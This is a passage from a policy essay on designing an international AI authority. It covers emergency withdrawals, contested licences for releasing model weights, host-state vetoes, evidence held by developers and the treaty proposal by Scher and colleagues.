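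Suppose *H* is 500 and *C* is 5. The authority should then act on any finding with more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. If it acted on many findings that each had a 2 per cent chance, about 98 in every 100 of those orders would rest on a wrong finding, even though each was sensible when issued. As the stakes rise, a careful authority will issue more mistaken orders and have a greater need for someone to find them quickly.

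Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the director-general could tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A similar rule would be useful for withdrawals, but the approval should come from an independent tribunal, since the council would appoint the director-general and share responsibility for any mistake. The official who hears from hospitals would have to act within hours or days.

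Pettit's defence cannot cover the power to attack another country's AI facilities, because later review cannot undo an attack and warning the target in time for a hearing would often defeat the attack's purpose. Scher and colleagues would let a state sabotage or even bomb such facilities as a last resort, if it had credible evidence that someone there was working towards superintelligence. The attacker would have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. The statement might expose a pretext, but an attacker that sat on the council could veto any finding against itself.

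Permission can be irreversible too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and an order to withdraw them will not recall the copies. The people who might die in an epidemic have to contest the licence before the release, but they don't know they are at risk and cannot see the evidence. A public advocate with access to the secret file would have to argue against the licence on their behalf.

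### When one or two states host most developers

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an authority that neither country joined could do little. The United States, for example, never joined the treaty that created the Seabed Authority, and in 2025 a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied to the American government for permission to mine the international seabed instead of waiting for the Seabed Authority. A powerful country that stayed out of an AI treaty could likewise let developers bypass the AI authority.

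This gives the host states great bargaining power. They may refuse to join unless they receive a veto over decisions about their own companies, and that veto would prevent anyone else from controlling those companies through the authority.

A possible compromise is to let countries help set the authority's mandate and budget but bar them from voting on cases that involve their own developers. The United States, China and Russia all accepted a similar rule when they joined the chemical weapons treaty, which bars members from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection of their own territory. But losing a leading company's main product would hurt a country much more than an inspection would. The United States also qualified its acceptance, because Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

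Other states would have some influence even if a host state refused to comply, because they could block the model in their own territory or stop buying from the developer. These measures might protect their hospitals less from a sudden failure than from a faulty product, and a pathogen made with the model elsewhere could still spread to those states.

### Evidence that only developers hold

A developer knows how it trained its model, what its internal tests found and how people have misused it. An authority without access to this information would have to guess or accept the developer's account. The developer could also defeat a sound finding by producing tests that nobody else could repeat.

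In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a superintelligent AI has authority over people. He argues that checks which normally work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand what the AI is doing. A human authority could face a milder version. The safeguards of inspection, reasons and appeal would all fail at once if none of the inspectors, officials or judges could examine the model properly.

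The power to inspect has to come before the power to license or withdraw. The whistleblower protections that Scher and colleagues propose would also help. They would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, and protect relatives who might suffer because of a disclosure.

States could also require the developer to prove that its model is safe, since it has most of the evidence. This requirement need not dominate the developer if the developer knows what it has to prove and an independent tribunal decides whether it has done so. But such proof may not yet be possible. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*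 (2026). If nobody can meet the standard, a licensing system amounts to a ban, and developers will waste their appeals on individual tests. Governments that want a ban should say so in the treaty, so that their citizens can debate it.

### Companies and great powers as the alternative

Supporters of an authority can reply that without one, a few companies and powerful governments make these decisions, and most people have even less ability to contest them. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later he wrote that companies' voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). Scher and colleagues write that if a private company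 built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

The reply is persuasive in the hospital's case. A developer can retire a model that the hospital relies on, and the American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users without giving them a hearing. An authority that had to warn the hospital and consider its request for temporary access would give it more control than it has now. The developer might be worse off, because it can already use its own country's courts and lobby its legislators.

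An international authority could also take away the control that competition gives customers by letting them switch models. When British hospitals lost Fable in June, they could switch to another model, but an international order might cover every model with the same dangerous ability. Switching protects only customers, however. It does not help people who would die in an epidemic that a model had helped to cause, and they currently have almost no way to contest the decision to release that model.

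The reply is much weaker as a defence of the treaty by Scher and colleagues. They concede that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the risk is smaller than on the current path. Their main comparison is with a company that controls a superintelligence, and almost any arrangement would be better than that. Compared with the present, the treaty would leave the decisions with the United States and China and oblige other countries to comply. The two powers now have reasons to expose each other's abuses, but they might agree to overlook them if they ruled the system jointly.

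A better-designed authority would be easier to defend, but it would also be harder to create because the host states would have to give up more. In the meantime, those states could adopt some of its safeguards themselves. The United States, for example, would not need a treaty to require its own officials to give foreign hospitals notice and a hearing before cutting them off.
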